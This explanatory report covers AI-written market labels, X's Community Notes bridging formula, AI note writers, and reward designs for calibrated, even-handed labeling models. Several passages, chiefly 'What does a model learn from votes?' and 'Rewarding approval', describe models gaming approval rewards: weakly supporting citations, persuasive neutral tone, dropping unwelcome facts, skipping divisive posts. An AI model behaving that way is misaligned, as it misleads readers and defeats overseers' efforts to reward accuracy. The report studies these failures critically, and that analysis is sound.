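If enough people act on a label, their trades can change the price it forecasts. Suppose an app shows a "bullish" tag to a million customers, and 0.5% of them respond by buying $200 of shares, for a total of $1 million. That would hardly affect the price of a stock with billions of dollars in daily trading, but it could noticeably raise the price of one that usually has $2 million.

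A worthless label can look accurate if it moves the price. Suppose an app chooses between "bullish" and "bearish" by tossing a coin, and each tag moves the price 1% in the direction it predicts. If the price would otherwise move at random, with a standard deviation of 2%, the tag will be right about 69% of the time. The app could add "69% likely" to every tag and be calibrated, even though it used no information about the companies.

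The price may fall back when the extra buying stops, and customers who bought late would then lose money to those who bought early. An operator can check whether customers' trades on its tags are moving prices by also measuring the accuracy of tags it never shows to anyone. If the tags predict prices only when customers can see them, the customers' trades are probably causing the apparent accuracy.

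A forecast can also turn out wrong because many people believe it. If everyone believes a label's forecast that a $50 share will rise to $55 tomorrow, they will try to buy it today. Their buying could push the price to $55 by this evening, leaving no rise for tomorrow.

CUHK Business School's *How retail investors use GenAI to navigate stock markets* describes a study of more than 1.7 million stock-related questions to a Chinese AI platform. When the AI gave a positive answer and users found it useful, the stock tended to have a higher return that day. The relationship was stronger when users gave the answer a thumbs-up or shared it.

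This pattern doesn't show whether the answers moved prices or whether prices rose first and led the AI to answer more positively. Wu Fan, one of the researchers, thinks the AI mainly repeats existing market sentiment, though users who trust its answers might also act on them and push the price up. Records of each user's trades and their exact times would help separate these explanations.

### Information or advice?

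Users of the Chinese platform responded well to short, opinionated answers and badly to long or complex ones. An operator that wanted to please them would have a reason to tell people what to buy instead of describing the news, and regulators treat investment advice differently from descriptions of the news.

In the US, the Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) Regulation Best Interest requires a broker that makes a recommendation to an ordinary investor to act in that customer's best interest. Whether a message counts as a recommendation depends on its content and context, including how closely it fits the particular customer and whether it could reasonably look like a call to act. FINRA, which oversees US brokers, has held since 2001 that a disclaimer can't remove a broker's duties if the message would reasonably count as a recommendation. In 2024 it reminded brokers that its existing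 rules also apply when they use generative AI.

Robinhood's statement that its digests are not recommendations doesn't settle whether they are. "Sell Tarnwick", shown to someone who owns the shares, looks much more like a recommendation than "This article is upbeat", which is information about a text. A digest of a customer's whole portfolio is harder to classify because it is personal but may not suggest any trade.

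Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) also distinguishes facts from opinions about what an investor should do. But it has long warned in its guidance that information can become advice if a firm selects it in a way that tends to influence the investor's decision. By that standard, a broker that told customers about Tarnwick's free replacement lids but left out the two earlier recalls might be giving advice, even without stating an opinion.

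## What happens when readers vote on which AI-written notes are shown?

Google and Robinhood decide which labels their users see, but X leaves that decision to volunteers, who rate each proposed note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". As DiResta explains, one aim was to reach people who would dismiss an official correction or never see it. X uses bridging, which ranks notes by agreement among people who usually disagree. A simple majority vote wouldn't achieve that aim, because whichever side had more raters could approve its own favourites.

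### How bridging works

The software codes the three ratings as 1, 0.5 and 0, then predicts what each rater u will give each note n. Laprevotte (2026) sets out the formula in *Needs More Ratings*:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the overall mean. The rater intercept, i_u, is higher for people who rate most notes generously. The rater factor, f_u, is a person's position on a scale of viewpoints, and the note factor, f_n, indicates which end of that scale the note appeals to. If the two factors have the same sign, their product is positive and the predicted rating rises. The note intercept, i_n, is the part of a note's popularity that remains after accounting for generosity and viewpoint. X shows a note if its intercept is at least 0.40, its factor is between −0.5 and 0.5, and it passes a few other checks.

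Every hour, the software finds the values that best fit the ratings that about 1.5 million people have given to about 3 million notes. It isn't told which side a rater is on, but *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) reports that, in practice, negative factors match left-leaning raters and positive ones match right-leaning raters.

Suppose volunteers propose two notes on the Tarnwick post. The first reads, "Anti-business activists are spreading panic again. The recall covers one model." The second reads, "The recall covers one model, about 40,000 cookers." Each note gets 80 ratings from people who usually defend companies (side A) and 20 from people who usually criticise them (side B). For simplicity, let μ be 0.2, every rater intercept 0, and the rater factor +1 on side A and −1 on side B.

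| | First note | Second note |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating from side A | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Average rating from side B | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Average of all 100 ratings | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Note factor | 0.45 | 0 |
| Note intercept | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Does X show it? | No | Yes |

The first note's values fit because 0.2 + 0.35 + 0.45 = 1.0 for side A and 0.2 + 0.35 − 0.45 = 0.1 for side B. The first note has the higher average only because side A has more raters. The formula attributes much of side A's enthusiasm to viewpoint, so the note fails. The second note passes, even though no rater is enthusiastic about it.

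Real intercepts would be a little lower, because the software pulls them toward zero. In effect, every note starts with about nine imaginary ratings of zero. If k people rate a note, and r is the average part of their ratings that the other terms leave unexplained,

i_n = r × k ÷ (k + 8.97)

The second note has an r of 0.5. With equal numbers of raters from each side, it would need 36 ratings to reach 0.40. A note that everyone rates "helpful" has an r of 0.8 and would need nine ratings, close to the practical minimum of ten on X.

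This penalty stops a few friends from pushing a note through, but it also holds back notes that raters like. Laprevotte found 178,783 notes that would pass if more people rated them the same way, a third of the notes that had failed only because of their intercept. Many never get enough ratings, because ratings often stop after a day or so. The penalty also means that, in the example, a "somewhat helpful" rating would count slightly against a note that was close to 0.40, because the rating leaves only 0.3 unexplained.

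X has run a second scoring model since late 2025 that can show notes with fewer ratings. Laprevotte proposes another rule, which would show a note once its support on both sides is at least as strong as that of several notes X has already shown. In a replay of 857,256 notes, this rule showed 75% of the notes that X had shown, plus 35,945 others. A broad sample of raters liked the additions about as much as the notes that only X's system would have shown.

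### How AI writers qualify

In September 2025, X opened an interface that lets anyone connect an AI writer. Raters who see the writer's drafts also see a notice that an AI wrote them.

Miller and colleagues describe three checks that a new AI writer must first pass on its latest 50 notes. At least 95% of the notes must have working links, and at least 98% must pass a filter for harassment and abuse. A model called ClaimOpinion then scores how well each note addresses the post's claim without adding opinion. At least 30% of the notes must score above the bottom fifth of notes that X has shown, and no more than 30% may score below the bottom twentieth. These are low thresholds, since 80% of shown notes score above the bottom fifth by definition. By June 2026, 65 accounts had started the process and 32 of them had submitted a note to raters.

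After that, a writer's quota depends on its hit rate, which is the number of its notes that raters found helpful, minus the number they found unhelpful, divided by all its notes. The main version of the calculation ignores undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, 15% allows 200 and 20% allows the maximum of 500. If raters find eight of a writer's last ten decided notes unhelpful, its quota drops to two a day.

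Human writers have a hit rate of about 1.4%, which is the share of their notes rated helpful (10.4%) minus the share rated unhelpful (9.0%). An AI writer with the same record could submit only about five notes a day, so to operate at scale it has to please raters more often than people do.

### A writer trained on votes

Past votes affected the Community Writer's models as well as the quota. SpaceXAI used the votes to post-train both CN Grok, which writes notes, and the Helpfulness Rejector, which predicts whether raters will approve a draft.

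Three other filters can reject a draft. One compares it with the Community Writer's 100 latest successes and 100 latest failures, to avoid repeating mistakes. Another examines screenshots of the post and of the pages the note cites. If a note claims that a video is old, for example, the cited page must show the same video in its original context. The last blocks revised notes that add too little to the first version.

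Once a note is up for a vote, a deletion model checks the note's ratings every minute. It estimates the probability that the note will fail, using logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. Its inputs are the number of ratings from each of three viewpoint groups. It can withdraw a note after three or four ratings if the probability of failure is very high, and otherwise waits for five ratings.

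In June 2026, the Community Writer wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of the notes shown, but its notes received 22% of all ratings. Per rating, it produced nearly four times as many shown notes as all other writers combined: (52 ÷ 22) ÷ (48 ÷ 78) ≈ 3.8.

The platform's staff produced these figures, but the code and ratings are public, so outsiders can check the counts. The staff's interpretation calls for more caution. The Community Writer uses few ratings partly because it deletes weak notes early, and any writer doing the same would look more efficient.

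The paper also reports that no human proposed a note on 42% of the posts where one was shown. Miller and colleagues take this to mean that volunteers saw the AI's note, found it helpful and saw no need to write another. But some volunteers may never have seen the post, and others may have thought it pointless to compete.

### Do AI notes do better than human ones?

Three groups outside X have compared AI and human notes. Li and Bakker built their own AI writer and ran it from November 2025 to January 2026. It wrote 1,614 notes, and people wrote 1,332 on the same set of posts. The notes received 108,169 ratings in total. Purnell's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026) analysed 423,915 notes for the R Street Institute, a US think tank. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) included a similar comparison in a study of notes that people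 and AI write together.

| Study | Notes compared | AI notes shown | Human notes shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Bakker | One AI writer and people, on the AI writer's posts | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Purnell | All notes, September 2025 to March 2026 | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| De and colleagues | Notes from February to May 2026 | 14.1% | 9.0% |

Li and Bakker's AI writer could see a post only after enough readers had flagged it, so people usually wrote their notes first. The median AI note received 22 ratings, and the median human note received 51. With fewer ratings, an AI note could fail where an equally good human note would pass. By the formula above, a note with an r of 0.5 would have an intercept of 0.36 after 22 ratings and fail, but 0.43 after 51 ratings and pass.

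To get around this, Li and Bakker compared individual ratings. Raters in the political centre scored AI notes about 0.10 higher than human notes on a scale from 0 to 1. The advantage was about the same among left-leaning raters but only 0.01 among right-leaning ones, so the preference for AI notes did not clearly hold across the political spectrum. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, the two ratings were equal in 71% of pairs. The AI note received the higher rating in 54% of the rest, a real but small advantage.

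Purnell's comparison, by contrast, favors the AI writers. They work from lists of posts that readers have already questioned, and the quotas restrict the weak writers among them, while the human average includes every writer. Also, about 18% of the human notes argued that a post was not misleading, and X never shows such notes. Leaving them out raises the human rate only to about 11%, so they explain little of the gap.

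The best volunteers did better than the average suggests. Indicator's *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes on X* lists an AI writer with 174 of its 1,143 notes rated helpful (15%). The human with the most notes rated helpful had 105 out of 443 (24%). AI writers also varied in Purnell's data, which showed that when raters reached a verdict, they found more than 86% of the notes from each of the seven busiest AI writers helpful, but only 32% and 46% of the notes from two smaller ones. Li and Bakker point to Gong and Wu's *Characterizing AI Fact-Checkers and Their Contributions on Community Notes* (2026) for a description of all the AI writers on X.

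Raters can tick reasons for their votes. Both Purnell and Li and Bakker found that raters praised the sources in AI notes more often than those in human notes, and called AI notes biased or speculative less often. Both also found that raters called AI and human notes "incorrect" about equally often.

The main complaint about AI notes was that they weren't needed. In Purnell's data, raters gave this reason in 51% of their "not helpful" ratings of AI notes, compared with 42% for human notes. One AI note correctly explained where a meme character came from but didn't take into account that the post was a joke. Similarly, if someone joked that Tarnwick's cookers should need a pilot's licence, an AI writer might explain that kitchen appliances are exempt.

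### Notes that Grok and volunteers write together

Collaborative Notes should help with this weakness, because volunteers can point out misunderstandings in Grok's draft. Grok can then write a new version, which raters judge as a separate note. De and colleagues studied all 19,146 versions written up to May 5, 2026, on 10,600 posts.

About 40% of the suggestions challenged a claim, 21% discussed whether the post needed a note, and 16% asked for more context. Another 5% objected to the use of AI. Nearly half of all the suggestions contained nothing verifiable. Grok adopted 38% of the suggestions that criticised a source, but only about 1% of those that expressed a value judgement.

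Final versions scored higher than first drafts on average, and notes with more revisions improved more. Some of this improvement may be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually low scores to rise when measured again. The worst drafts improved most, which would also happen if their first scores were partly bad luck. In a fairer test, new raters would compare the first and last versions without knowing which was which.

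X showed only 1.8% of these notes to the public. Even if that figure counts every version separately, at most about 3% of the posts had a note shown. The main obstacle was a lack of votes. The median collaborative note had five raters across all its versions, while the median was 12 for other AI notes and 23 for human ones. With the values from the Tarnwick example, five unanimous "helpful" ratings would produce an intercept of only 0.29.

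Only 41% of the people who rated the first version of a note came back to rate the second, so each revision has to collect ratings almost from scratch. De and colleagues suggest carrying earlier ratings forward, with an adjustment based on people who rated both versions. This seems worth trying, because 76.5% of the posts with a collaborative note had no other proposed note.

### Can raters recognise the truth?

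People who usually disagree can still share a mistake, and an accurate note can fail because one side dislikes it. Purnell's figures for politics show the second problem. X showed 5.7% of human notes on politics, compared with 8.9% of human notes overall. For AI notes, the figures were 15.8% and 18.0%. ISD's *The trust-consensus paradox* also describes a system that covers a vast range of content but works less well on polarising topics. A small group may also be able to block notes on purpose. Laprevotte cites simulations in which 5% to 20% of raters, acting together, could suppress helpful notes.

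The vote also controls only whether a note appears under the post, so people can still share a draft that raters haven't approved. In October 2025, an AI writer proposed a note claiming that an MSNBC video of a protest in Boston dated from 2017. The video was new, and raters never approved the note. But people who could see the draft shared screenshots of it, and Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim in a post that has since disappeared, according to CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025).

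Voting does catch errors. CJR found AI notes that treated Donald Trump as a former president during his second term, and raters kept them off the site. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which 97% of the notes on COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate. That is reassuring about the voting system, but the notes in the study were written before AI writers joined, and there are plenty of authoritative sources on vaccines.

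We can learn little from this evidence about AI notes on breaking stories. The three comparisons of AI and human notes all measured approval, so they can't show which notes were more accurate. Fact-checkers could judge the accuracy of a random sample of approved and rejected notes without knowing who wrote them. Their judgements would be imperfect, but wouldn't depend on which notes were popular.

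According to *Fact-checking at a crossroads* (2026), professional fact-checkers value community systems for covering more claims than professionals can, but worry about uneven quality, bias and slow publication.

### What does a model learn from votes?

A model trained on approval may learn to win votes in ways that don't help readers. It could cite a respected news agency whose article only loosely supports the note, or use a neutral tone to make a weak argument sound careful. Human writers can do this too, but a system that proposes thousands of notes gets far more feedback on what works. The ratings don't show whether this is happening. AI notes get better marks for tone and sources but not for correctness, which is consistent with these tactics but also with an honest writer who is good at finding sources.

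A writer can also raise its success rate by avoiding difficult posts. The Community Writer's first filter does this deliberately, to save raters' time. On the largest list of posts, it removed about a quarter of those where a human note later succeeded. If notes on divisive topics usually fail, a model that predicts success will tend to drop divisive posts, even if those posts most need correction.

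Bridging provides some protection because flattering one side raises a note's factor and not its intercept, so a trick has to work on both sides to succeed. The screenshot filter also checks evidence that a hurried rater might skip. But if raters seldom open the links, training on their votes does little to teach a model to cite links that support the note. Rewarding accuracy directly would help, but someone would have to judge whether each note is accurate.

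### Does it matter who writes the notes?

In November 2025, CJR found that eight AI accounts wrote 5% to 10% of the notes the public saw each day. By May 2026, the share had reached half, according to Indicator. Indicator described the people behind the bots as hobbyists and researchers, but DiResta found that X itself runs the six bots that now dominate.

A few authors wrote many of the notes even before AI began writing them. Indicator found in an earlier analysis that the top 1% of authors wrote almost a third of the helpful notes in 2024, and the top 7.5% wrote half. Fortune (2025) reported that the most prolific English-language contributor was a bot-like account that had submitted more than 43,000 notes about crypto scams by March 2025.

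Still, 7.5% of the authors was more than 2,000 people, who would have had different interests and made different mistakes. If one system writes half the notes, the same mistake can appear on thousands of posts. Losing a few productive AI accounts would also leave the public with fewer notes, Purnell warns.

X says that raters have the final say. The Community Writer has no private access to the system and is subject to the same checks and quotas as any other AI writer. This is a good answer to the fear that X could force a note onto a post, but it is less convincing about which notes people get to vote on, because X also compiles the lists of posts, sets the quotas and runs the scoring.

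Rivals may not be able to compete on equal terms either. X prohibits developers from using its content or interfaces to train or fine-tune foundation models, which are large general models such as Grok. Other companies may therefore be unable to build their own version of CN Grok, even though the Community Writer's code is open. X could reduce this advantage by licensing its notes and ratings for training.

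### Will the volunteers stay?

Human writers were leaving before AI writers arrived. Of the people who wrote their first note in the first half of 2023, 63% were still active six months later, compared with 44% of those who started in the second half of 2024.

Having a note rejected may be one reason volunteers stop writing. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025), as described by Indicator, compares authors whose first note scored just above 0.40 with authors whose first note scored just below it. The notes should be about equally good, but X showed only the first group's, and those authors were 5% more likely to write again. The effect is small, but AI writers could make rejection more common. They can propose notes but not rate them, so every AI note adds to human raters' work and may take attention from a volunteer's note.

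So far, people don't seem to be writing fewer notes. Purnell counted about 60,000 to 70,000 human notes a month from September 2025 to February 2026, with no downward trend. The March count of 54,433 is incomplete because Purnell downloaded the data on March 23, and the full month probably had at least as many notes as the others. However, these figures end before AI writers produced half of the visible notes. The total could also have stayed steady despite a loss of newcomers if experienced volunteers were writing more.

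Miller and colleagues suggest that AI could keep raters interested, because raters find it satisfying to vote for a note that then appears. In their data, 29% of the ratings on the Community Writer's notes went to notes that X showed, compared with 17% for the most successful human writers. They did not test whether this kept raters voting.

Losing raters would be more serious than losing writers. The Community Writer needs raters' votes to get its notes shown, and SpaceXAI needs those votes to train the next version. Human writers would also be hard to replace completely, since 30% of the posts with a shown note in June 2026 had no AI proposal. Miller and colleagues observe that human notes often do best on topics that move fast or require nuance.

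## How could a labeling model be trained to be accurate, calibrated and even-handed?

The Community Writer's models learn from raters' votes, but a developer could reward something else. In reinforcement learning, a model produces an answer, a formula called the reward scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The model gets better at whatever the reward measures, which may not be what the developer intended.

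| Target of the training | What the model should learn | Where the research below tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Truth with honest confidence | Pick the likeliest answer and state how likely it is | Quiz questions, maths, biographies |
| Consistency | Give the same label when only irrelevant details change | Moral, medical, legal and personal dilemmas |
| Approval | Write what people find helpful or trustworthy | Community Notes, news headlines |
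| Removing a known bias | Stop leaning toward one label | Buy-or-sell decisions, stock ratings |

Of these, only Community Notes and the financial decisions are labels or close to them. The other results come from different tasks and may not apply to labeling.

### Rewarding honest confidence

The usual reward for questions with known answers is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess scores the same as a well-supported verdict, and abstaining scores the same as an error. This reward therefore favors guessing over abstaining and does nothing to encourage a model to report its doubts.

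A proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, removes this problem because a forecaster gets its best expected score by stating the probability it actually holds. Suppose a model estimates a 70% chance that the Tarnwick post is false. If it states a probability of q, its expected Brier score is 0.7 × (1 − q)² + 0.3 × q², where lower is better.

| Stated probability | Expected Brier score | Expected plain error |
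|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The formula simplifies to 0.21 + (q − 0.7)², so any forecast other than 70% has a worse expected score. The last column shows the plain distance between forecast and outcome, which is not a proper scoring rule, and a model trained on it would learn to claim certainty.

The Brier score is not enough when the model also chooses which answer to give. It could reply that Tarnwick makes bicycles, state 0% confidence and get a perfect score. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, therefore combine it with a reward for being right:

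reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the model's stated confidence in its answer. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states p as its confidence, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p), or p². For the Tarnwick post, the expected reward would be 0.49 for the verdict "false", 0.09 for "true", and 0 for the bicycle answer. The model gets the highest expected reward by choosing the most likely answer and stating its real probability.

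Some proper scoring rules don't work here. The log score, for example, penalises confident errors without limit. If it replaced the Brier score in the formula, a model whose best answer was 60% likely to be right would get an average reward of about −0.07 for giving that answer with 60% confidence. It could get zero by giving an answer that was certain to be wrong, with 0% confidence.

Damani and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on questions that require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so that the model often had good reason to be unsure.

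| | Right-or-wrong reward | Reward with calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the training task | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Expected calibration error on the training task | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Accuracy on six other tasks | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Expected calibration error on six other tasks | 0.46 | 0.21 |

Calibration improved greatly with almost no loss of accuracy. On the six other tasks, the original model's calibration error was 0.40, so ordinary training had made it worse. An error of 0.21 is still poor. On unfamiliar tasks, the model's confidences in contradictory answers also tended to add up to more than 100%. A labeler trained on old fact-checks might have the same trouble with breaking news.

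Telling the ordinarily trained model to reason about its uncertainty lowered its error on the training task only from 0.37 to 0.34, so the reward matters much more than the prompt. Operators who can't retrain their main model could train a second model to predict when the first is right, though training and running two large models is expensive. The better of two such predictors had an error of 0.07 on the training task and 0.24 on the others. It was worse than the retrained model at telling right answers from wrong ones on the unfamiliar tasks, but better in maths.

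*RL-ARC* (2026) extends this method by also using the confidence a model expresses partway through its reasoning, and *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) extends it to reasoning about a distribution of possible answers. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning is unnecessary when the right label is known, because a developer can apply the scoring rule directly to the model's probabilities and avoid the noise from sampling answers. Reinforcement learning suits cases where the developer can see only the result of the action the model chose.

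Training a labeling model directly on a fact-checker's archive would work, because every claim in the archive has a verdict. Votes on a Community Note show only whether raters liked that note, not whether they would have liked a different one.

The model learns to predict the reference standard, including its mistakes, and its estimates reflect the standard's mix of claims. If a developer counted every verdict except "true" as false, a model trained on the fact-checkers' archives would learn to assign a 92% probability of being false to a claim it had no information about. That is far too high for the posts that X users question. Training on a random sample of the posts the labeler will see could fix this, but scoring rules can't.

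### Rewarding text that helps readers forecast

A summary makes many claims, so a single probability can't cover them all. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) instead rewards a text for how well it helps a reader answer a related question. The reader assigns probabilities to possible answers, and the reward is the logarithm of the probability given to the right one.

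Suppose the question is whether Tarnwick recalled every model, and the correct answer is "no". After reading "The recall notice lists one model", a reader might put 95% on "no", for a reward of about −0.05. After reading "Reports about the recall differ", the reader might put 50% on "no", for a reward of −0.69. A text that wrongly convinced the reader that every model was recalled, leaving 5% on "no", would get −3.0. The log score causes less trouble here because someone else sets the question, so the model can't avoid a penalty by deliberately giving a false answer.

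In the first stage of training, the model writes many paragraphs on the same topic, and a stronger model merges them into one, stating each claim with confidence that matches how often it appeared. If 90% of the paragraphs name the same band as the answer to a music question, the merged paragraph gives that answer with about 90% confidence. The first model then learns to imitate these merged paragraphs. In the second stage, reinforcement learning rewards it for helping a simulated reader forecast correctly.

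Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on trivia questions, then tested it with human readers, telling them to ignore what they already knew. These readers' forecasts were at least as accurate as those of people who read text from a model trained only to be factual, and much better calibrated. In tests with simulated readers, the benefits extended to science questions and biographies.

One weakness of the calibrated models was that their biographies included more claims that were correct but imprecise, which raised their accuracy scores. A labeler could similarly learn to write "Tarnwick has recalled some cookers", which is safer than "40,000 cookers" but less useful.

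For summaries, the choice of questions would matter most. If every question were about the number of cookers and the injuries, training would not reward the model for mentioning the free replacement lids. A developer could reduce one-sided framing by letting the company's critics and defenders write questions, but someone would still have to decide how many questions each side gets.

### Rewarding consistency

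A developer who wants the same standard for everyone can train on pairs of posts that differ only in something irrelevant, such as the author's party. A simple method adds a penalty for any difference between the two scores:

total loss = Brier score + λ × (score of version 1 − score of version 2)²

The developer chooses λ, which sets how much weight consistency gets relative to accuracy. The formula needs the Brier score because a model that called every post "false" would be perfectly consistent.

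In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) had AI models rewrite 24,070 two-option scenarios without changing the facts. Some rewrites emphasised different values, so the same online post could appear as a danger to people or as a contested idea that starts a debate. The others changed the time horizon or made an option more vivid. The rewrites changed the decisions of three small open models in 22% to 32% of cases overall.

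Emphasising values had the largest effect, changing 36% to 47% of decisions. But ordinary paraphrases without deliberate framing changed 18% to 22%, so perhaps half of that effect was general instability. Vivid wording had no more effect than paraphrasing. The researchers aimed each framing at the option the model had originally rejected, so these rates are closer to a worst case than to what a labeler would typically show.

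Instructions to be objective made the models less consistent, raising the overall rate of changed decisions to between 51% and 53%. Deciding by coin toss would produce a rate of 50%, so the instructions may have made the answers erratic instead of more sensitive to framing. The researchers lowered the rate to between 13% and 21% by telling the model to rely on its core values and suppressing the internal signals that respond most to urgency and vividness. This method is applied while the model is running, so it is an alternative to consistency training and doesn't test whether that training works.

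Consistency training can also erase differences that matter. Suppose two accounts post equally many warnings about faulty products, with no other evidence. The first account's warnings have been true 90% of the time and the second's 30%. A labeler that uses these records would have an average Brier score of 0.15. If training forces it to score both accounts the same, the best it can do is give every warning a 60% chance of being true, and its Brier score worsens to 0.24. It would still look calibrated overall, because 60% of the warnings would be true.

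The developer therefore has to decide which details are irrelevant. An account's own record is reasonable to use. A party's average record is harder to defend, since using it would penalize honest members for other people's falsehoods. Wording is the hardest to judge, because changing just one word, from "every pressure cooker" to "a pressure cooker", makes the Tarnwick post true.

When an AI writes the pairs, the two versions may accidentally differ in their facts. Feroz and Kunst (2026), in *Can AI Debias the News?*, told OpenAI's o3-mini to replace emotive words in ten headlines and their subheadings with milder synonyms while preserving the facts. Conservative raters who compared the versions judged that a factual claim had changed in 24% of comparisons. Training a labeler to treat both versions alike in every such pair could teach it to miss factual differences.

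### Rewarding approval

Human approval is the reward that has been tested most directly on a labeler, since the Community Writer learned from past votes. Approval can reflect qualities that are hard to put in a formula, such as whether a note is needed. But people can reward only what they notice. If a note with an unwelcome fact gets 70% approval and the same note without it gets 80%, training will favour leaving the fact out, even though nobody asked for that.

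Feroz and Kunst give a related warning, though they prompted a model to rewrite text rather than training one. In their second experiment, o3-mini could rephrase whole headlines from MSNBC, a left-leaning outlet, in a style that suited conservatives. One headline called a policy a license to discriminate. The new version described regulations "viewed as permitting discrimination", which turned an accusation into a report of somebody's opinion.

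Conservatives trusted the rewritten headlines more than the originals by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale, and liberals by 0.16. But raters who compared the versions thought a factual claim had changed in 38% of their judgements. Rewarding a model for cross-party trust would encourage these edits whether they corrected an exaggeration or hid a fair criticism.

The way developers collect approval can also distort it. They often show raters two drafts and ask which is better. When 100 conservatives saw original headlines beside versions that only swapped in milder synonyms, they rated the milder versions as slightly less biased (59.4 versus 63.1 out of 100). The difference was not significant in the main experiment, where people saw only one version of each headline. Readers of a label also see only one version, so training on comparisons may reward improvements they would never notice.

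Training a model for human approval can also damage its calibration. Band and colleagues cite evidence that models trained on human preferences tend to be badly calibrated on multiple-choice questions. In that case, rescaling the model's scores by a constant is enough to fix the problem.

### Can simulated readers replace real ones?

Reinforcement learning may need hundreds of thousands of ratings, so it is tempting to use simulated readers in place of people. Feroz and Kunst tested simulated readers by giving o3-mini each human participant's age, gender, race and attitudes and asking it to answer as that person. The table shows how the rewriting changed conservatives' ratings on seven-point scales.

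| Rewriting and rating | Real readers | Simulated readers |
|---|---|---|
| Synonyms only: trust | +0.05 (not significant) | +0.27 |
| Synonyms only: perceived bias | −0.09 (not significant) | −0.44 |
| Rephrased headlines: trust | +0.37 | +0.54 |
| Rephrased headlines: perceived bias | −0.34 | −0.96 |

The model overestimated how well its own edits worked, especially the superficial ones. Five other OpenAI models also predicted that swapping in synonyms would help. For the rephrased headlines, three of the six models wrongly predicted that liberals would react badly, and all six wrongly predicted a stronger effect on people who identified strongly with their political side. A developer who trained a labeler on these simulated readers would teach it to swap words, and its scores would rise even though real readers felt no difference.

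Band and colleagues had much better results with simulated readers, and training a model with them also improved real people's forecasts. This is probably because the simulated readers' task was easier. They had to extract "75% confidence" from a paragraph, which takes reading comprehension, whereas predicting whether a conservative will trust a headline takes knowledge of that person's psychology. Simulated readers may be good enough to test whether a label is clear, but developers should measure trust and persuasion on real people.

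### Adjusting a known bias directly

If a developer has already measured a bias, it may be possible to correct it without retraining the model. Park, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Your AI, On a Dial*, did this for the tendency to recommend buying or selling shares. They gave five open models equally strong arguments for both decisions on 427 stocks and calculated

bias = (buy decisions − sell decisions) ÷ (buy decisions + sell decisions)

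A score of zero means equal numbers of each. The researchers then looked for a single neuron (one of the many numbers a model computes for each piece of text) that strongly affected the choice. Adding a constant to that number raises or lowers the bias score. They tuned the constant on half of the stocks and checked it on the other half before choosing which neuron to use.

| Model | Bias before | Bias after | Decisions changed |
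|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +0.575 | −0.010 | 29.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | +0.623 | −0.026 | 32.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | +0.095 | +0.010 | 21.1% |

The other two models, from Google and Mistral, were already close to zero and needed no adjustment. Scores on seven tests of general and financial skills changed by at most 1.6 percentage points.

Qwen3-8B originally chose "buy" about 79% of the time. Bringing that down to 50% required changing at least 29% of its decisions, and nearly all the changes were in the intended direction. For DeepSeek's model, the correction required changing only about 4% of decisions, but 21% changed. Most of those changes cancelled each other out, so a small correction to the average came with many changed decisions on individual stocks. Some of these changes may be ordinary randomness between runs.

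A bias score of zero also doesn't mean the decisions are accurate. If shares rise more often than they fall, it could be sensible to lean toward "buy" when the arguments are balanced. The dial corrects only the overall lean, not a preference for certain companies or industries. When Qwen3-8B had to search for its own evidence in earnings calls, the bias score at the neutral setting was about three times as far from zero as before, so operators may have to recalibrate for each task.

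The dial has an advantage over instructions on long inputs. As the input grew from about 550 to 16,000 tokens (words or parts of words), a prompt telling Qwen3-8B to be pessimistic became less effective, while the dial's effect held steady. But an operator could also use the dial to make every label slightly more optimistic without changing the published prompt. The dial also requires access to the model's internals, which companies that rent a commercial model don't have.

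Hu and Zhao used training to counter a different bias, models' tendency to copy analysts' ratings. They used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The rejected answers followed the analyst's reasoning. To produce the preferred answers, the researchers removed the analyst's opinions, told a model how the stock had performed and asked it to reason toward that result.

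| Model | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 33.1% | 35.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 33.4% | 37.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.1% | 38.2% |

These gains are real, and larger than those from deleting opinionated sentences, but always answering "neutral" would have scored 40%. The results also measure accuracy rather than copying, so they are indirect evidence that the models became more independent. Training on the preferred answers is also risky because their author knew the outcome. If a share price fell because of an event that nobody could have predicted from the report, the model would learn to give confident reasons for bad luck. Rewarding calibrated probabilities would suit such an uncertain task better.

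### When the rewards conflict

A developer could add several of these rewards together, but when they favor different labels, the result would depend on how each reward is weighted. Suppose a labeler has two drafts for the Tarnwick post. "False: the recall covers one model" is 90% likely to be accurate, and 50% of raters would approve of it. "The size of the recall is disputed" is 60% likely to be accurate, and 85% of raters would approve of it. The accuracy reward is p², where p is the probability that the draft is accurate, as in the formula from Damani and colleagues.

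| | "False" | "Disputed" |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy reward | 0.81 | 0.36 |
| Approval | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| Total if approval has a weight of 1 | 1.31 | 1.21 |
| Total if approval has a weight of 2 | 1.81 | 2.06 |

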